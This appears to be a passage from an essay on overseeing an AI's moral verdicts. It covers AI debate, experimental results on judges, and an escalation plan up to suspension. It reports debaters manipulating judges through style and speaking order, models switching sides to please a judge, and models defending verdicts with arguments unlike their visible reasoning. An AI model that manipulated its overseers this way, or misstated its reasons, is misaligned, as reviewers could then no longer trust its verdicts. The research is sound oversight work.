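To measure how much the assistant lowers reviewers' sensitivity, the organisers can plant divergent verdicts that unaided panels confirmed in earlier months and give the assistant to a random half of the reviewers. About 32 confirmed divergences in each half are enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% with 80% power. Reviewers should still answer blind before they see any help.

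### Debate between AI systems

Debate is another way to make a difficult verdict easier to review. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so each debater does best by arguing truthfully.

In the housing example, one AI would defend the rule that puts families first and the other would attack it. The opponent might point out that the rule places a family in a cramped flat ahead of a single man who sleeps in his car. The defender would have to justify that or change the rule. The reviewers could then judge this one comparison without checking the whole argument. If the argument had 100 steps and one was unsound, a reviewer who checked one random step would miss the flaw 99% of the time, but an opponent trying to win would have a reason to look for it.

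Some formal versions of debate suit spot checks well because, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they need only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. They also treat those judgments as defining what is correct. In practice, the question left for people to judge may be as contested as the original. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that breaking up a hard, loosely defined task can leave parts on which experts disagree, though it still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. People may well still disagree about the man in his car, but they can see which point they disagree on.

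### What the experiments found

The best evidence from human judges concerns disputed facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as whether homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. Some sessions had two AI debaters, and others had a single AI adviser that argued for the true answer half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, about half of them abandoned that answer.

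*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Participants judged claims about little-known technologies, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing between the two options would have raised accuracy to about 50%. Combining the votes of several judges gave a higher accuracy of 62.5%. Letting groups of judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

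AI judges were a poor substitute for people in the same experiments. Debate made one leading model, GPT-5.2, more accurate, but it did not clearly help most others when researchers gave them no particular beliefs beforehand. Debate may also become less useful as AI systems get further ahead of their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the system under review became stronger.

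Research on moral debates has mostly not used human judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), four models debated 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and a weaker model picked the winners. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study could not measure whether the winning side was right. When debaters could choose a side, they often abandoned their earlier view for one that suited the description of the judge. When debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured whoever spoke second. The judge also chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing, so its prior view probably had a strong influence on its decisions.

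Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate 1,000 heavily disputed posts from the Reddit forum where users ask who was in the wrong. The models argued without a judge until they agreed or had completed four rounds. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of cases. When they took turns, they agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. Whether the models agree can therefore depend on who speaks first, so agreement is weak evidence that the arguments settled anything. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

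*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tests how well a model can defend whatever verdict it gives, so no correct answer is needed. One AI identifies the type of argument the model used and asks the standard critical questions for it. Two AI judges then score whether the model's replies are believable, relevant and sufficient. If an AI excused the mother because reading the messages might prevent self-harm, it would have to explain how likely that harm was and whether she could have found out another way.

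One test questioned nine models about their verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. The models generally defended their verdicts well, and questioning them revealed self-contradictions and false premises. But each model whose reasoning was visible justified its answer with a different type of argument from the one in its reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. A good defence also doesn't show that people would accept the verdict. Human reviewers could still use the same questions to find out what a disputed verdict depends on.

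None of these experiments tested whether debate helps people judge moral verdicts. A study could have a large panel deliberate on a set of cases for a day, then check whether people who only read a debate about those cases come closer to the panel's answers than people who read nothing. If they did, that would show that debate can replace some of the deliberation, but not that the answers are correct.

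### Does persuasion replace judgment?

The main objection to debate is that a more persuasive speaker may win with a worse answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 369 people, using debates about detective stories whose culprit was known. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or keep returning to an early piece of information. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The rewrites moved judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary debater's style might matter less.

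Speaking order mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a manipulative style.

Honest debaters can steer a judge too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of true evidence affects how people interpret it. In the mother's case, one debater could dwell on the boy's collapsing marks and the other on the promise, without either saying anything false. Moral debates may be especially vulnerable, because people can agree on every fact and still have to decide how much each one counts. Without a known correct answer to check the verdict against, nobody would notice if the wrong side won.

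Reviewers who avoid debate are still exposed to persuasion, because an AI's verdict usually comes with one-sided reasons. The single-adviser results suggest that hearing one side is worse than hearing two. People with mainstream views on COVID-19 became 7.5 points less accurate after talking to one adviser, but 6.9 points more accurate after a debate. Organisers can also remove some of the unfair advantages in a debate by limiting the length of speeches, using the same model for both sides, and reversing the speaking order for half of the judges.

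Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose. Participants who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. That doesn't prove such a checklist would help, because more careful readers may notice evidence more often.

This reply is convincing for facts but only partly for values. An 8.6-point shift could reverse a 55–45 split but not an 80–20 one, so organisers should not treat a narrow vote after a debate as settling a moral question. They can safely use debate to find out what a verdict depends on, with blind answers or longer deliberation as the standard. For policy questions, a lasting disagreement may itself be the useful result. *KITA AI* (2026) describes a system that has AI agents argue for different groups and ethical outlooks, and reports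 a failure to agree as an outcome. A housing office could use it to learn who is likely to object and why, though real applicants would have to confirm those objections.

### An order of escalation

Most verdicts need only a small chance of review, and the expensive methods can wait until something looks wrong. For the stream of a million answers a month, a workable order is:

1. Random check. Reviewers judge 1,000 random verdicts blind, and a panel confirms any divergence. The organisers move to the next step if more than four verdicts diverge, if two confirmed divergences concern the same narrow subject, or if even one is severe.
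2. Focused review. Reviewers judge 20 fresh random cases from the affected slice, such as questions about promises to the dead. Organisers can add reworded questions and an AI debate to find out what the verdicts depend on. If reviewers flag at least eight of the 20 random cases in an ordinarily uncontested slice, the problem is probably systematic.
3. Longer deliberation. If people disagree about the cases, or the AI gives a reason they had not considered, about 100 people spend a day on them with material from both sides. If nearly everyone already rejects the verdicts, the organisers can skip this step.
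4. Suspension. If people still reject the verdicts, the AI stops giving them in that slice. It can still explain the considerations on each side and say that it isn't offering a conclusion.

A verdict that sets a policy should go straight to the third step, before the policy takes effect. Severe cases may justify suspending the slice before investigating. If deliberation took two months to arrange, the AI would give 800 more divergent answers about promises to the dead in the meantime.

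An early suspension has a cost, because the slice may turn out to be fine. Suppose the slice gets 500 questions a month, and that if the problem is real, 400 of the answers diverge. Let q be the probability that the problem is real, and let one divergent answer do h times as much harm as one ordinary answer does good. Suspension is worthwhile if

400 × h × q > 100 × q + 500 × (1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 1.25 / (h + 1). If a divergent answer does as much harm as an ordinary one does good, the organisers should be at least 63% sure before they suspend. If it does five times as much harm, 21% is enough. The calculation treats divergent answers as harmful, which they may not be if the AI is right and the panel wrong. That is a reason to make suspensions temporary and to let the AI's reasons reach the people who deliberate.

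While the slice is suspended, the AI can keep producing verdicts that only reviewers see. The organisers can lift the suspension once a corrected version passes a new test. If 59 random cases from the slice contain no divergence, the slice's divergence rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. The 59 must exclude any cases the developers used to correct the AI.
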